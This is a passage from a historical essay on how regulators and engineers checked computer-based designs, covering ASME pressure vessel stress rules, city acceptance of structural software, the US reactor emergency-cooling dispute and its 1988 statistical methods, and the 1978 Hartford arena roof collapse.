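The Pressure Vessel Research Committee, funded by fabricators and users, checked the curve on real vessels. Its engineers measured the peak strains on model vessels about 30 cm across and full-size vessels about 90 cm across, then pressurized them repeatedly. No cracks started at stresses below the allowed level, and none went through a wall in less than three times the allowed number of cycles. These results supported the curve but showed that a factor of 20 in cycles on small specimens could shrink to about 3 on a vessel.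 The agreement applies to the carbon and low-alloy steels tested, under pressure cycles, and the results scattered so widely that ASME called for more research.

The designer also has to count the cycles correctly. ASME gives the example of a point where pressure causes a stress of 138 MPa and a sudden temperature change adds 483 MPa. The temperature change happens 10,000 times, and the pressure rises from zero to full 1,000 times. Since 1,000 of the temperature changes can coincide with the pressure rises, the designer has to count 1,000 cycles of 621 MPa and 9,000 of 483 MPa. Working out the damage from pressure and temperature separately and adding the results would understate it, because a small increase in stress range can greatly shorten fatigue life.

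For each kind of cycle, the designer divides the expected number of cycles by the number the curve allows. The total of these fractions, the usage factor, may not exceed 1. This method assumes that the order of the cycles does not matter, although in tests it does. Large cycles at the start shorten life, while a gradual increase in their size can raise the total at failure to 4 or 5. More accurate methods existed, but the committee kept the simple one because designers seldom know the sequence of loads in advance.

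### What the stress limits leave out

ASME listed eight ways a vessel can fail. The main stress limits dealt with bursting or gross distortion, progressive distortion, and fatigue. Buckling depends on shape and stiffness as well as stress, so it needed special rules. The Code guarded against brittle fracture (sudden cracking without much stretching) through the choice of material, and left corrosion and radiation damage to the designer.

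Section III also had explicit temperature limits. Above a certain temperature, steel creeps, meaning it keeps stretching slowly under a constant load. The committee could not agree on satisfactory rules for secondary and peak stress in those conditions, so it restricted Section III to 700°F (371°C) for carbon and low-alloy steels and 800°F (427°C) for stainless steels of the common austenitic type. A Code Case later extended the rules to 1,100°F and 1,200°F (593°C and 649°C), with modifications, while ASME worked on permanent ones.

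The Atomic Energy Commission had asked C F Braun & Co whether the rules would suit the pipes of reactors cooled by liquid sodium, which would run hot for 30 years and go through severe temperature changes. The published creep strengths were for 100,000 hours, or 12 to 15 years of service, and the committee had often extrapolated them from shorter tests. Engineers at the firm and at United Nuclear unanimously concluded that the nuclear codes could not be used for these pipes without modification. They stressed that this was not a criticism of the codes as applied to the plants they were written for.

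### The classification table

The limits work only if the designer puts each stress in the right category. If pressure causes a bending stress of 400 MPa in the example steel, the design fails the check when the stress is primary (limit 260 MPa) but may pass when it is secondary (limit 520 MPa). ASME conceded that in many cases the category is not obvious and "considerable judgement is required".

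The committee therefore drew up a table that specifies the category for most situations in vessel design. It wanted to standardize the decision and replace individual designers' judgment with "the judgement of the writers of the Code". For instance, the table in the 1968 edition of Section III classifies bending from pressure at the center of a flat end as primary, and bending where the end joins the cylinder as secondary. At the center nothing else can take over the load, whereas at the joint a little yielding lets the two parts fit.

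The committee's explanation is direct evidence that computation did not replace engineering judgment. People still had to decide which of the calculated stresses were dangerous. The table moved much of that decision from individual designers to a group of specialists, who made it once for everyone.

Using the table, two designers with the same stresses would reach the same answer, an inspector could check it, and anyone who disagreed could raise the matter with ASME. But a mistake in the table would affect every vessel designed with it, and the designer still had to classify any case it did not cover.

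Specialists also disagreed about how to classify some stresses. When the inside of a pipe or vessel is hotter than the outside, the temperature difference causes stress through the wall. The Special Committee classed this as a peak stress, which matters only for fatigue. It acknowledged that part of the stress can distort the vessel, but thought the exception was safe. The committee that wrote the 1968 draft code for nuclear piping, also sponsored by ASME, classed part of the same stress as secondary, which made it subject to the $3\,S_m$ limit as well. C F Braun & Co thought the piping committee's approach was well justified.

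Other choices by the Special Committee also depended on judgment. Local membrane stress beside a nozzle is self-limiting, like a secondary stress, but the committee classed it as primary to prevent too much distortion. To combine stresses in different directions, it chose the maximum shear theory, which uses the difference described earlier, although a rival theory fit experiments better. The shear theory was slightly more conservative, easier to apply and more convenient for fatigue analysis.

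The rules for skipping a fatigue analysis let designers of vessels with few or mild cycles avoid one of the most laborious parts of the work. ASME listed the assumptions behind the rules and admitted that some were unsafe on their own. One of these was that no notch more than doubles the local stress, although the Code specified a factor of 4 for some shapes. The committee believed that the cautious assumptions outweighed the unsafe ones. Designers who used the exemption relied on that belief without having to examine it.

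### Measured stresses and the first programs

ASME's new rules let designers find the stresses by either calculation or measurement, and Division 2 had an appendix on experimental stress analysis. An engineer could attach strain gauges, small sensors that measure stretching, to a vessel or model and check the results against the same limits that applied to calculated stresses. A measurement could therefore replace the analysis, whereas under the aircraft rule tests mainly support it.

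Most designers calculated, at first by hand. Jones described how the engineer divided the vessel into simple shapes with known solutions, such as cylinders, cones and rings, then solved for the forces that made neighboring pieces move and rotate together while the loads stayed in balance. The method was slow, worked poorly for complicated shapes, and made it hard to include stresses from heat. C F Braun & Co concluded that the new rules implied "almost mandatory use of high-speed digital computers", and thought that nuclear plants justified their use.

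The early programs mostly automated the hand method. Carl Friedrich wrote SEAL-SHELL-2 (1963) at the Westinghouse Bettis laboratory. It represented a vessel as a stack of short conical rings, and engineers used it on naval reactor vessels well into the 1970s. At the University of California, Berkeley, Edward Wilson, Ray Clough and Y. Rashid developed finite-element programs that divided the metal itself into small triangles and quadrilaterals. These could handle thick and awkward parts, but only as flat slices or as shapes that are the same all the way around, so they could not model a vessel with a nozzle on one side. In the mid-1960s, Arturs Kalnins found a partial way around this by splitting an uneven load into a series of regular waves around the vessel, solving for each wave and adding the results. His method worked well for a simple overturning force but was cumbersome for most other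 loads.

The Code limits the average stress through the wall and the bending stress, which varies across it. Programs based on shell theory, such as Friedrich's, calculate both directly. Newer programs that divide the wall into solid elements calculate separate stresses at many points through the thickness, and the analyst has to extract the average and bending stresses from them. The analyst also has to choose the line through the wall along which to do this, which is easy in a plain cylinder and much harder near a nozzle.

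Programs with practical three-dimensional elements came into commercial use around 1970, seven years after Section III. ANSYS, one of the first, let engineers calculate temperatures and stresses with the same model, instead of using separate programs as before. But few people had done such an analysis. Jones recalled a saying from the time that someone who knew of the technology was knowledgeable, someone who had seen an analysis done was qualified, and someone who had done one was an expert.

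## City building departments and the first computer calculations, 1969 to 1995

Building codes had long let engineers show by calculation that a beam or column was strong enough, so city officials, unlike ASME's committee, did not have to decide which stresses were dangerous. But computers made the arithmetic harder for them to check. A plan checker, who reviews a design before the city issues a permit, could follow a hand calculation line by line, while a computer printout showed the answers without the intermediate steps.

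In June 1969 a committee of the American Concrete Institute (ACI), which writes the model code for concrete buildings in the United States, surveyed how cities handled computer calculations. *Survey of Procedures for Acceptance of Electronic Computer Calculations by Building Officials* (ACI Committee 118, 1971) analyzed replies from 40 US and 11 Canadian cities. Only Los Angeles and San Diego had adopted rules for accepting programs, and San Francisco was about to follow. Toronto's procedure, which the committee found nowhere else, was to have all major designs checked independently with the city's own programs.

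### New York's first programs

New York's building department worked out a test for computer calculations before it had any formal rules for them. In 1970 the engineering firm Silman brought it a program for designing composite steel beams, which carry load together with the concrete slab above them. According to Architectural Record's *Structural Design and Thinking in Approximations*, a first-hand account from the firm, the department asked for typical calculations done by hand and then by the program, to show that the answers matched. Silman ran the program on a rented IBM 1130, which took many minutes to solve fairly simple problems. The department made comparison with hand calculations its standard procedure, and Silman filed the first nine programs.

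The test was a form of verification. Nobody had to validate the usual equations, because engineers already relied on them. But agreement on a few typical beams is weak evidence that the results for an unusual beam are correct.

In July 1971 Minkin sent the department's engineers its formal rules, *Rules Relating to Structural Designs Based on Electronic Computer Computations* (1971), which took effect that September. In November the department accepted CP 2, a program for designing concrete floors by Ramesh Chandra of the firm Severud Associates. The acceptance memo (Goldstein, 1971) mostly lists the program's limits. CP 2 dealt only with vertical loads, so it could not check a building against wind. It could handle at most 13 spans, and the engineer had to design the columns by other means. It assumed that the floors above and below held the columns rigidly. Engineers could choose whether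 to treat the part of a beam inside a column as infinitely stiff, and Goldstein advised them to study that choice for each structure. Users also had to comply with two of the July rules.

These written limits defined when CP 2 was valid, and somebody then had to keep them up to date. The program used the allowable stresses from ACI's 1963 code, and ACI published a new edition in 1971. New York did not rescind the memos until December 2023, when the New York City Department of Buildings' *Rescinding Directive, Letters, and Memoranda* (2023) withdrew them with dozens of other documents that no longer applied under current codes.

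### The concrete code asks for the calculation

ACI Committee 118 concentrated on individual calculations. Its *Recommended Documentation for Computer Calculation Submittals to Building Officials* (1973) set out what an engineer should submit with a computed design, and expressly left out what to submit when asking a city to accept a program. The committee returned to programs in 1976, when it wrote specifications for four types used on concrete structures and asked the programs' authors for abstracts. Its *Review of Computer Program Abstracts* (1978) reported on the abstracts it received. An abstract can describe what a program is meant to do, but it is poor evidence that the program does it correctly.

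By 1995 the concrete code also had a rule on computer calculations. Section 1.2.2 of the American Concrete Institute's *Building Code Requirements for Structural Concrete (ACI 318-95) and Commentary (ACI 318R-95)* (1995) allowed computer analyses and designs "provided design assumptions, user input, and computer-generated output are submitted". It did not require anyone to approve or test the program.

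The commentary, which is printed beside the code but is not part of it, explains the committee's intent. Documented computer output is acceptable in place of manual calculations, and officials should normally ask only for "skeleton data", meaning enough input and output to review the design in detail and compare it with a hand calculation or another program. The input should identify each member with its loads and span, and the output should give the forces and bending moments at key points. For columns, the committee also wanted to see the factors by which the program had increased the moments to allow for slenderness.

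Section 1.2.1 makes this check easier by requiring drawings that bear the seal of a registered engineer or architect and show the design loads, the concrete strength, and the size and position of every structural part. A plan checker can therefore compare the input with the drawings without understanding the program.

The code was stricter about tests on scale models, which could supplement calculations but not replace them. The commentary recommended that an engineer or architect experienced in the technique carry out these tests. It gave no similar advice about who should run a computer program.

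### One beam, three ways of checking

Cities could therefore approve the program, have engineers file the input and output, or recompute the design themselves. A simple example shows how much the choice matters. A concrete beam spans 8 metres and carries a load $w$ of 30 kilonewtons per metre. If its supports hold both ends rigidly, the bending moment is $wL^2/12$, or 160 kilonewton-metres, at each end, and half that in the middle. If the ends can turn freely, the moment is zero at the ends and 240 in the middle. The forces balance in both cases, because

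$$M_{\text{middle}} + \frac{M_{\text{left}} + M_{\text{right}}}{2} = \frac{wL^2}{8} = 240 \text{ kN·m}$$

Suppose the engineer enters the supports as rigid, but the drawings show the beam resting on bearings that let its ends turn. The engineer puts in enough steel at the middle for a moment of 80, but the real moment there is 240. A plan checker who applies the equation to the printout gets 80 + 160 = 240 and finds nothing wrong. Running the same input through another program will give the same answers. To find the mistake, the checker has to compare the supports in the input with those in the drawings.

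Other mistakes would come to light in different ways:

| Mistake | Approve the program | File input and output | Recompute from the drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer types a load of 3 instead of 30 | Missed | Found if the checker compares the input with the drawings | Found |
| Program contains an error | Found if the test problems expose it | Found if the results fail a hand check | Usually found |
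| Engineer assumes rigid supports | Missed | Found if the checker questions the assumption | Found unless the checker assumes the same |
| Engineer uses a program outside its limits | Found if the checker knows the limits | Often missed | Found if the second program suits the structure |
| Someone alters the printout | Missed | Found if the numbers no longer agree | Found |
| Builder leaves out some of the steel | Missed | Missed | Missed |

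Altered printouts are a risk. In Japan, an architect was found in 2005 to have falsified calculations made with government-certified programs. Calculations can also rest on unjustified assumptions, and one about bracing contributed to the collapse of the Hartford arena roof in 1978. Only an inspector on site can find steel missing from the building.

Filing also depends on the engineer knowing which assumptions to list. In a 2003 column, José Izquierdo-Encarnación, then president of the American Concrete Institute, warned that the user of a "black box program" does not normally know the assumptions built into it. A program might, for example, treat the bottom of a column as rigidly fixed when its footing can tilt in the soil, or ignore the twisting of a building. He thought such hidden assumptions could violate mandatory requirements of the concrete code without the engineer knowing.

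Izquierdo-Encarnación's column also described inexperienced engineers using meshes that were too coarse. The program then smooths the few values it has calculated into diagrams that "look impressive" but do not represent the real forces. In a concrete wall around an elevator shaft, a badly chosen mesh can give the wrong stiffness and lead the designer to misjudge how much load the rest of the building must carry. The engineer could file this output and still satisfy section 1.2.2. The column gave no count of buildings affected, so it is evidence of how these errors arise but not of how often.

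### Approved programs today

The Los Angeles Department of Building and Safety still has rules for accepting programs, set out in *Computer Software Program Solutions* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. The department recommends, but does not require, that engineers submit a program for acceptance before using it. Its published standards are mostly about documentation. The user's guide must let the city's engineers work out what kind of analysis the program does, verify the input and interpret the results. The output must show the date, the software version, all the input data and important intermediate results.

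The department also requires a licensed engineer or architect to sign and seal every sheet of output filed. The professional responsible for the design must verify the input, review the output and be able to show general familiarity with the program. Applicants supply hand calculations for anything the program does not cover and for any spot-checks needed to verify the results.

Hong Kong goes further and publishes a list of accepted programs, the Buildings Department's *Pre-accepted Structural Program* (2025). It has more than 400 entries, but most have lapsed because an acceptance lasts at most three years unless the department renews it. An entry usually covers a single version, so ETABS, a program for analyzing buildings, appears more than 20 times. Many entries cover only part of a program. The department accepted several versions of ETABS only for static linear analysis, which assumes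 steady loads and a structure that deforms in proportion to them. It accepted COSMOS/M, a finite-element program, for only three types of element, and it excluded one combination of dead load and wind when it accepted a column-design program.

These restrictions let a plan checker see when an engineer has gone beyond what the department examined. Applicants must describe a program in some detail to get it accepted. The form used by the government's housing office, the Independent Checking Unit's *Application for Prior-acceptance / Renewal of Structural / Geotechnical Computer Program*, requires the program's manual, flowcharts, areas of application and assumptions.

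However, acceptance does not make the city responsible for the program. The Hong Kong Buildings Department's *Pre-accepted Computer Programs* (2013) gives no warranty and disclaims responsibility for any losses if a program proves defective. Users must assure themselves of seven things. Some depend on the project, such as whether the program suits the case and whether the mathematical model is correct. Others include whether the calculations are accurate and whether the underlying theory and algorithms are correct, which an engineer might have expected acceptance to settle. On a separate form for housing projects, the Independent Checking Unit has a chief structural engineer confirm that he or she has assessed the programs and considers them suitable.

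An approval on the list can also outlast the conditions that justified it. A version of ETABS from the 1990s is approved until February 2028, and a program that designs steelwork to a 1990 British standard is approved until April 2027. The department leaves users to ensure that their programs are compatible with Hong Kong's newer steel and concrete codes.

### Who does the second calculation

Some cities now rely on a program's reputation. Under San José's *Use of Computer Software in Analysis and Design of Structures* (2023), plan checkers usually verify only the input and output of software with a long history of use, such as ETABS, though the engineer must also supply the input data on disk for complex models or dynamic analysis. If a design office wrote the software for itself, the engineer must check sample calculations by hand or with another program that the reviewer accepts. New York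 asked Silman for something similar in 1970.

San José's rule resembles the aircraft rule that allows analysis where experience has shown it to be reliable, but the FAA looks mainly for tests of similar structures, while San José looks for widespread use. Thousands of users are likely to notice if a program adds up forces wrongly, but much less likely to notice if they have all assumed rigid supports where the real ones can rotate.

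In 1969 Toronto repeated the calculations for major designs itself. The San José and Los Angeles rules don't require the city to do this, and the applicant supplies the additional calculations. A second program or a hand calculation can expose an error in the first program, but an engineer who misread the supports may well misread them again. Toronto avoided this problem because the city did the checking, but it had to have its own staff, computers and programs. Independent engineers now do similar work on some buildings designed with earthquake simulation.

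## Reactor accident codes, from the 1971 dispute to statistical analysis

A plan checker can verify a computer's beam calculation by hand, but nobody could do that for the accident that most worried US reactor regulators in the late 1960s, the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. A full-scale test would have required deliberately breaking such a pipe in a large reactor, so regulators relied on computer programs that simulated the accident. Nuclear engineers call these programs codes, but they are not safety codes.

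The fuel in a reactor sits inside tens of thousands of thin zirconium-alloy tubes, called cladding. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a 1970s account that sides with the critics, explains why losing the cooling water is dangerous. Flowing water keeps the cladding at about 600°F (316°C). If the water escapes, the chain reaction stops, but radioactive fission products keep giving off heat, called decay heat, which is enough to melt the fuel. An emergency core cooling system has to flood the core with new water within a minute or so.

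Regulators had long counted on the containment, the strong building around the reactor, to hold the radioactivity even if the fuel melted. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how experts reviewing two large plants in 1966 realized that a molten core might break through the containment. After that, public safety depended mainly on the emergency cooling.

### The Idaho tests

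The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing. The AEC planned to test emergency cooling in stages at its site in Idaho. The last stage was LOFT (loss-of-fluid test), a 50-megawatt reactor in which engineers would break a pipe while the core was hot. According to an NRC history of reactor regulation, the AEC at first scheduled the nuclear tests for 1971 and 1972, but by early 1970 it did not expect them before late 1974. Utilities kept ordering plants during the delay, which came about because the contractor had managed the work poorly, a change in the project's purpose had forced a redesign, and the AEC was giving priority to breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use.

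In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four preliminary "semiscale" tests. They electrically heated a 9-inch model core (a commercial core is 144 inches long), let the water escape, and injected emergency water. Steam rushing out of the vessel blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of that water left through the break without reaching the core.

The model was a poor copy of a power plant because it had one cooling loop instead of two to four, which left the water fewer other ways in. The tests were therefore strong evidence against the programs, which had not predicted the result, but they only weakly suggested that a real system would fail.

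Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee also found that cladding became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F (1,371°C) or 35 minutes at 1,950°F (1,066°C), although manufacturers held that it would not fail below 2,700°F (1,482°C). Brittle cladding can shatter and let the core collapse into a heap that water cannot get through. The cladding also swelled more than industry tests had indicated, which could block the channels between the rods.

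The AEC tried to keep the semiscale results quiet until the *Washington Post* reported them on May 26, 1971. In June, before its own task force had finished studying the programs, it issued interim criteria that took effect at once. Manufacturers had to show by calculation that the cladding would stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C) and that no more than 1% of it would react with water or steam. Because of the Idaho tests, they also had to assume that emergency water injected during the blowdown, the first rush of coolant out of the break, never reached the core. Some plants would have to reduce power, by an estimated 2% at Indian Point 2 in New York and 7 or 8% at two reactors in Florida.

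The criteria did not settle the dispute. In December 1971 the board considering a license for Indian Point 2 announced that it did not have enough information to grant one. By then the AEC had decided to hold national hearings.

### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The parties to the hearings were the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the four US reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities, and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups advised by the Union of Concerned Scientists (Ford and Kendall, 1974). Ford, who had a degree in economics, and Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the technical case against the AEC. The board that took the evidence consisted of AEC employees. By April 1973 it had sat for 122 days and the transcript ran to more than 22,000 pages, according to the AEC's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff*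 (1973).

The most damaging evidence came from the AEC's own experts. Morris Rosen, who headed a branch reviewing reactor systems, and his deputy Robert Colmar had warned the task force on June 1, 1971, that the programs could not predict the system's performance reliably enough to support licensing. Colmar called the interim criteria "a triumph of hope over reason." In January 1972 the AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post, and Colmar asked for a transfer.

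Norman Lauben, a member of the task force, testified that reducing one variable in the programs by 20% could change the predicted result from acceptable cooling to a meltdown. Other witnesses said a 20% error was within measurement uncertainty. The task force's chairman, Stephen Hanauer, disagreed with Lauben about the criteria but admitted that Lauben understood that area better than he did. P. L. Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist, read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his reservations.

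Milton Shaw, who directed the AEC's reactor development, defended the criteria. When Ford asked him whether a heat-transfer formula in the criteria came from experiments under steady or changing conditions, Shaw could not say. The question was an obvious one, because conditions in such an accident change within seconds.

Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, had a broader objection. He wrote to the AEC's chairman of "a basic distrust of very elaborate calculations of complex situations," especially when no full-scale experiment had checked them. He acknowledged that such experiments were expensive but noted that the government had paid for full-scale tests of nuclear weapons. An analyst can address Lauben's objection by varying the doubtful number, but this does not address Weinberg's, because the equations themselves may be wrong.

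The staff argued that the calculations were cautious enough even if they were not accurate. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, agreed that some parts of the analysis had not been proven conservative, but judged that reactors could operate without undue risk if manufacturers applied the criteria properly. Three of the four manufacturers thought the criteria too strict. Kendall and Ford argued that the AEC had no basis for licensing water-cooled reactors at all.

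The two sides also disagreed about how open the process was. The staff said the AEC chose to release its internal memoranda, while the critics said it did so under threat of a lawsuit. In autumn 1972, with the hearings unfinished, the AEC told licensing boards to disregard the cooling question and proceed with seventeen new plants. A court upheld the AEC's reliance on the interim criteria (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975).

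### Appendix K

The commissioners announced the final rule on December 28, 1973, largely as the staff had proposed it. It has two parts. Section 50.46 of the federal nuclear regulations sets limits on the calculated results, and Appendix K says how to calculate them. The eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* gives the limits:

| Calculated result | Limit |
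|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,200°F (1,204°C) |
| Oxidation of the cladding at any point | 17% of its thickness |
| Hydrogen from the reaction of cladding with water or steam | 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted |
| Shape of the core | Water can still cool it |
| Long-term cooling | Core stays at an acceptably low temperature |

Hot zirconium takes oxygen from steam and becomes brittle, and the Oak Ridge tests had shown that the damage depends on time as well as temperature. The staff therefore replaced the single limit of 2,300°F with a lower temperature limit and a new limit on oxidation.

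Appendix K has about 40 required or acceptable features. The eCFR's *ECCS Evaluation Models* includes these assumptions:

| Part of the calculation | What the analyst must assume |
|---|---|
| Reactor power before the accident | Normally at least 102% of the licensed level |
| Decay heat from fission products | 120% of the values in a 1971 draft standard |
| Reaction of hot cladding with steam | The rate from a 1962 formula, with unlimited steam |
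| Emergency water injected while steam is sweeping it out of the break | All of it is lost |
| Core refilling at less than one inch per second | Only steam cools the fuel |
| Emergency equipment | The most damaging single failure has happened |

Suppose a reactor licensed at 3,000 megawatts of heat still gives off 4% of that, or 120 megawatts, a minute after it shuts down. The analyst has to use 120 × 1.02 × 1.2, or about 147 megawatts. The other assumptions also raise the calculated temperature, so the result is deliberately higher than a realistic prediction.

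Like ASME's table of stress categories, Appendix K moved judgment from designers into the rule. Much of the dispute under the interim criteria had been about how far to trust each manufacturer's program. Appendix K left room for some error in the program, as long as it was smaller than the margin created by the pessimistic assumptions. Manufacturers also had to show that their results converged as they refined the mesh and time steps, test how sensitive the results were to their choices, and give the regulator the full program on request. They had to compare the program with experiments only "to the extent practicable."

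In 1973 nobody could measure how much margin the assumptions provided. Kendall called the changes from the interim criteria largely "cosmetic" because the basic knowledge was still missing. Appendix K also accepted a formula by Dougall and Rohsenow for the heat that steam and droplets carry away from hot cladding, and later research showed that it overstated the cooling in some conditions. Although the rule was meant to be cautious, it allowed any manufacturer to use this unsafe formula for more than a decade.

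### LOFT and the 1988 amendment

LOFT ran its first nuclear test in December 1978, seven years later than first planned, and the cladding stayed well below 2,200°F. The reactor produced about a sixtieth of the heat of a large commercial one, so engineers still needed programs to apply its results to a power plant. But they could now check those programs against measurements from a real nuclear core that had lost its water.

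By 1988 the NRC had concluded that Appendix K gave much higher temperatures than a real accident would (Federal Register, 1988). It amended section 50.46 to allow realistic programs. A company using one must compare it with experiments, estimate the uncertainty, and show a "high level of probability" that the results stay within the limits. The NRC considered a 95% probability high enough. Companies could also keep using Appendix K.

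One commenter argued that the amendment was illegal because its only purpose was to save money, and saw nothing wrong with a large safety margin. The NRC did estimate that a 5% increase in power would be worth $18 million to $127 million to a plant, but it replied that regulators need safety factors because they are uncertain, and can reduce them as they learn more. Excess margin also uses money that could improve safety elsewhere.

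The same commenter pointed out that full-scale results were not yet available on whether emergency water would bypass the core, the question that had started the dispute in 1970. The NRC answered that it had small-scale results and one full-scale test, which had shown more margin than it expected from the small tests. A single test is limited evidence, but this one directly addressed the disputed question.

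The NRC let existing programs keep the Dougall-Rohsenow formula because comparisons with its own realistic programs showed a large margin overall. A company loses this permission if changes to its program lower the calculated temperature by 50°F (28°C) or more.

The amendment also requires a company to report, at least once a year, any error it finds that affects the calculated temperature, and to report within 30 days if the effect exceeds 50°F. The sizes of the errors are added even when their directions are opposite, so if one error raises the temperature by 40°F and another lowers it by 30°F, the total is 70°F and the company has 30 days to report. Some companies wanted to report only errors in the unsafe direction. The NRC refused, because a large error in either direction raises doubts about the whole program.

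### How CSAU estimates the uncertainty

The rule does not prescribe a method for estimating uncertainty. The NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance*, also known as Regulatory Guide 1.157, gives guidance on realistic calculations. The NRC also developed a procedure of its own, called CSAU (code scaling, applicability and uncertainty). Its 14 steps come down to these:

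1. Choose one type of accident and one type of plant.
2. Ask a panel of experts to list the physical processes in each phase of the accident and rank them by their effect on the cladding temperature.
3. Fix one version of the program, document it, and check that its equations cover the highly ranked processes.
4. Run the program on experiments of different sizes, dividing up the equipment in the same way as in the plant model.
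5. Use the differences between calculation and measurement to set a range for each important quantity, and check whether the errors grow with size.
6. Add the uncertainty about the plant itself, such as its power and the condition of its fuel when the pipe breaks.
7. Vary all these quantities in calculations for the plant, combine the effects, and compare the 95th percentile with the limit.

Judgment is most important in the second step. If the panel gives a process a low rank, the analysts may never estimate its uncertainty.

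Two groups reviewed the method before the NRC amended the rule, and both were generally favorable, though some reviewers doubted that it would work for small breaks or for the phase when water refills the core. The NRC went ahead because companies did not have to use CSAU, which the agency wanted mainly to check their submissions. Twenty years of experience had convinced the agency that the best way to review a company's method was to run an independent analysis with a different one. Toronto's building department had checked major designs on the same principle.

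### Why 59 runs

In the first CSAU demonstration, analysts ran the program a limited number of times, fitted a simple equation to the results, and sampled the equation thousands of times. This method becomes laborious when many inputs are uncertain. Analysts later used a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in the 1940s. They draw a random value for every uncertain input, run the program, and repeat.

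Each run has a 95% chance of giving a temperature below the 95th percentile. The chance that all of $n$ independent runs do so is $0.95^n$, so the chance that at least one run exceeds the 95th percentile is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

The chance that at least one random run reaches the 95th percentile of possible results is 94.9% with 58 runs and 95.2% with 59. An analyst who takes the highest of 59 results can therefore be 95% confident that it is at least as high as the 95th percentile. If that result is below 2,200°F, the design passes. The analyst needs 59 runs whether 5 inputs are uncertain or 50.

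One 95% figure is the share of possible accidents that the temperature covers, and the other is the chance that a random set of runs will produce a temperature covering at least that share. The highest result varies from one set of runs to the next. If a company ran two sets of 59 and reported only the lower maximum, its confidence would fall to about 90.5%, so it has to fix the sample in advance. Applying the rule to temperature, oxidation and hydrogen together takes 124 runs.

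The main objection is that all 59 runs solve the same equations. Suppose the highest result is 2,100°F, but the equations leave out a process that would add 150°F. The true temperature would be 2,250°F, which is over the limit, and running the program more times would not reveal the error. For the same reason, random sampling could not have corrected a 1970 program that could not represent steam sweeping the emergency water out of the break.

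Defenders reply that sampling is only the last step. The earlier comparisons with experiments should expose physical processes that the code omits, and analysts can adjust the result for any consistent error. This reply holds within the range of conditions for which the experiments validate the code, but it is weaker for a process that appears only at full size, which is why the full-scale test of emergency water mattered so much.

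### Programs that calculate stress

The NRC can use simpler checks for programs that calculate stresses in pipes, pumps and their supports, because exact solutions exist for many simple shapes. The NRC's *Special Topics for Mechanical Components* is section 3.9.1 of the Standard Review Plan, the manual its staff use to judge applications. Applicants describe the program and its limits, then show that it solves a set of test problems correctly. They can compare its answers with any of four things:

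- hand calculations
- published solutions
- accepted experiments
- a similar program that the NRC accepts.

Piping programs must also solve benchmark problems that the NRC published in 1980, the year after it shut five reactors over errors in earthquake calculations for pipes.

All of these except the experiments are forms of verification. None of the four covers how an engineer models a particular pipe, so the NRC still has to review how applicants use a program that has passed.

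### The rules in 2026

In July 2026, section 50.46 still had the 1973 limits and both routes for meeting them. Appendix K still took its decay heat from the 1971 draft standard, although NRC staff had considered replacing it with a 1994 edition. The agency relaxed the power assumption in 2000, when, according to the NRC, most analyses still used Appendix K. A company can now assume less than 102% of licensed power if it shows that its instruments measure power accurately enough.

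The cladding limits have been harder to change. Cladding absorbs hydrogen during normal operation, and later tests showed that this can make it brittle before oxidation reaches 17%. The NRC proposed new limits in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), and its staff drafted a final rule. Ralph Meyer petitioned the agency in 2022 to amend section 50.46, and it denied the petition in 2025. Even a perfect simulation would not solve this problem, because the program only calculates how much the cladding oxidizes, and the NRC sets the limit for how much is safe.

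## Four accepted calculations that were wrong, 1978 to 2005

The NRC's test problems for stress programs check whether a program gives the right answer when the problem is set up correctly. Between 1978 and 2005, engineers found serious errors in four sets of structural calculations that owners or officials had already accepted, and only one of the errors was inside a program.

### The Hartford Civic Center roof, 1978

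Early on January 18, 1978, the roof of an arena in Hartford, Connecticut, fell 25 metres to the floor under the weight of snow. About 5,000 people had watched a basketball game there a few hours earlier, but the building was empty and nobody was hurt.

The roof was a space frame, two grids of steel bars joined by diagonals. It covered 110 by 91 metres and rested on four pylons. Martin and Delatte describe in *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (2001) how the engineers departed from usual practice in several ways to save money, then relied on an advanced computer analysis to verify that the roof was safe.

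The load on the roof put the bars in the top layer into compression. A slender bar in compression can buckle, which means that it bows sideways and gives way at a force far below the one that would crush the steel. For a bar with hinged ends, the critical force is

$$P = \frac{\pi^2 E I}{L^2}$$

Here $E$ is the stiffness of the steel, $I$ measures how well the cross-section resists bending, and $L$ is the distance between the points where the bar is held in line. If $L$ doubles, the bar buckles at a quarter of the force.

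The engineers assumed that braces would hold the top bars every 4.57 metres, but in the finished roof the outer bars had no effective brace along their full 9.14 metres. *Hartford Civic Center Arena Roof Collapse* (Martin, 1999) gives figures for a connection that the builders used along two edges of the roof. The allowed force was 160,000 pounds (712 kilonewtons) with the bracing the designers assumed, and 15,440 pounds (69 kilonewtons) as built. Doubling the unbraced length explains a drop to a quarter of the assumed figure, and other weaknesses in the bars and joints explain the rest.

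The computer model could not have revealed the problem. It included only the top and bottom bars and the main diagonals, and left out the smaller members meant to provide bracing. It also applied the roof's weight only at the main joints. Lev Zetlin Associates, which investigated the collapse for the city, concluded that a fuller model would have shown the designers that the bars were unstable.

According to the firm, the outer bars on the east and west sides had to carry about 9.5 times the force they should have, an overload of 852%. The designers had also underestimated the weight of the frame by about 20%. The total load on the night of the collapse was about half of what the roof should have been able to carry.

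The firm that designed the roof disputed these findings, and a consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a weld that held up the scoreboard. A second investigating firm, Loomis and Loomis, thought that the bars had twisted before they bowed, but it agreed that gross design errors had caused the collapse.

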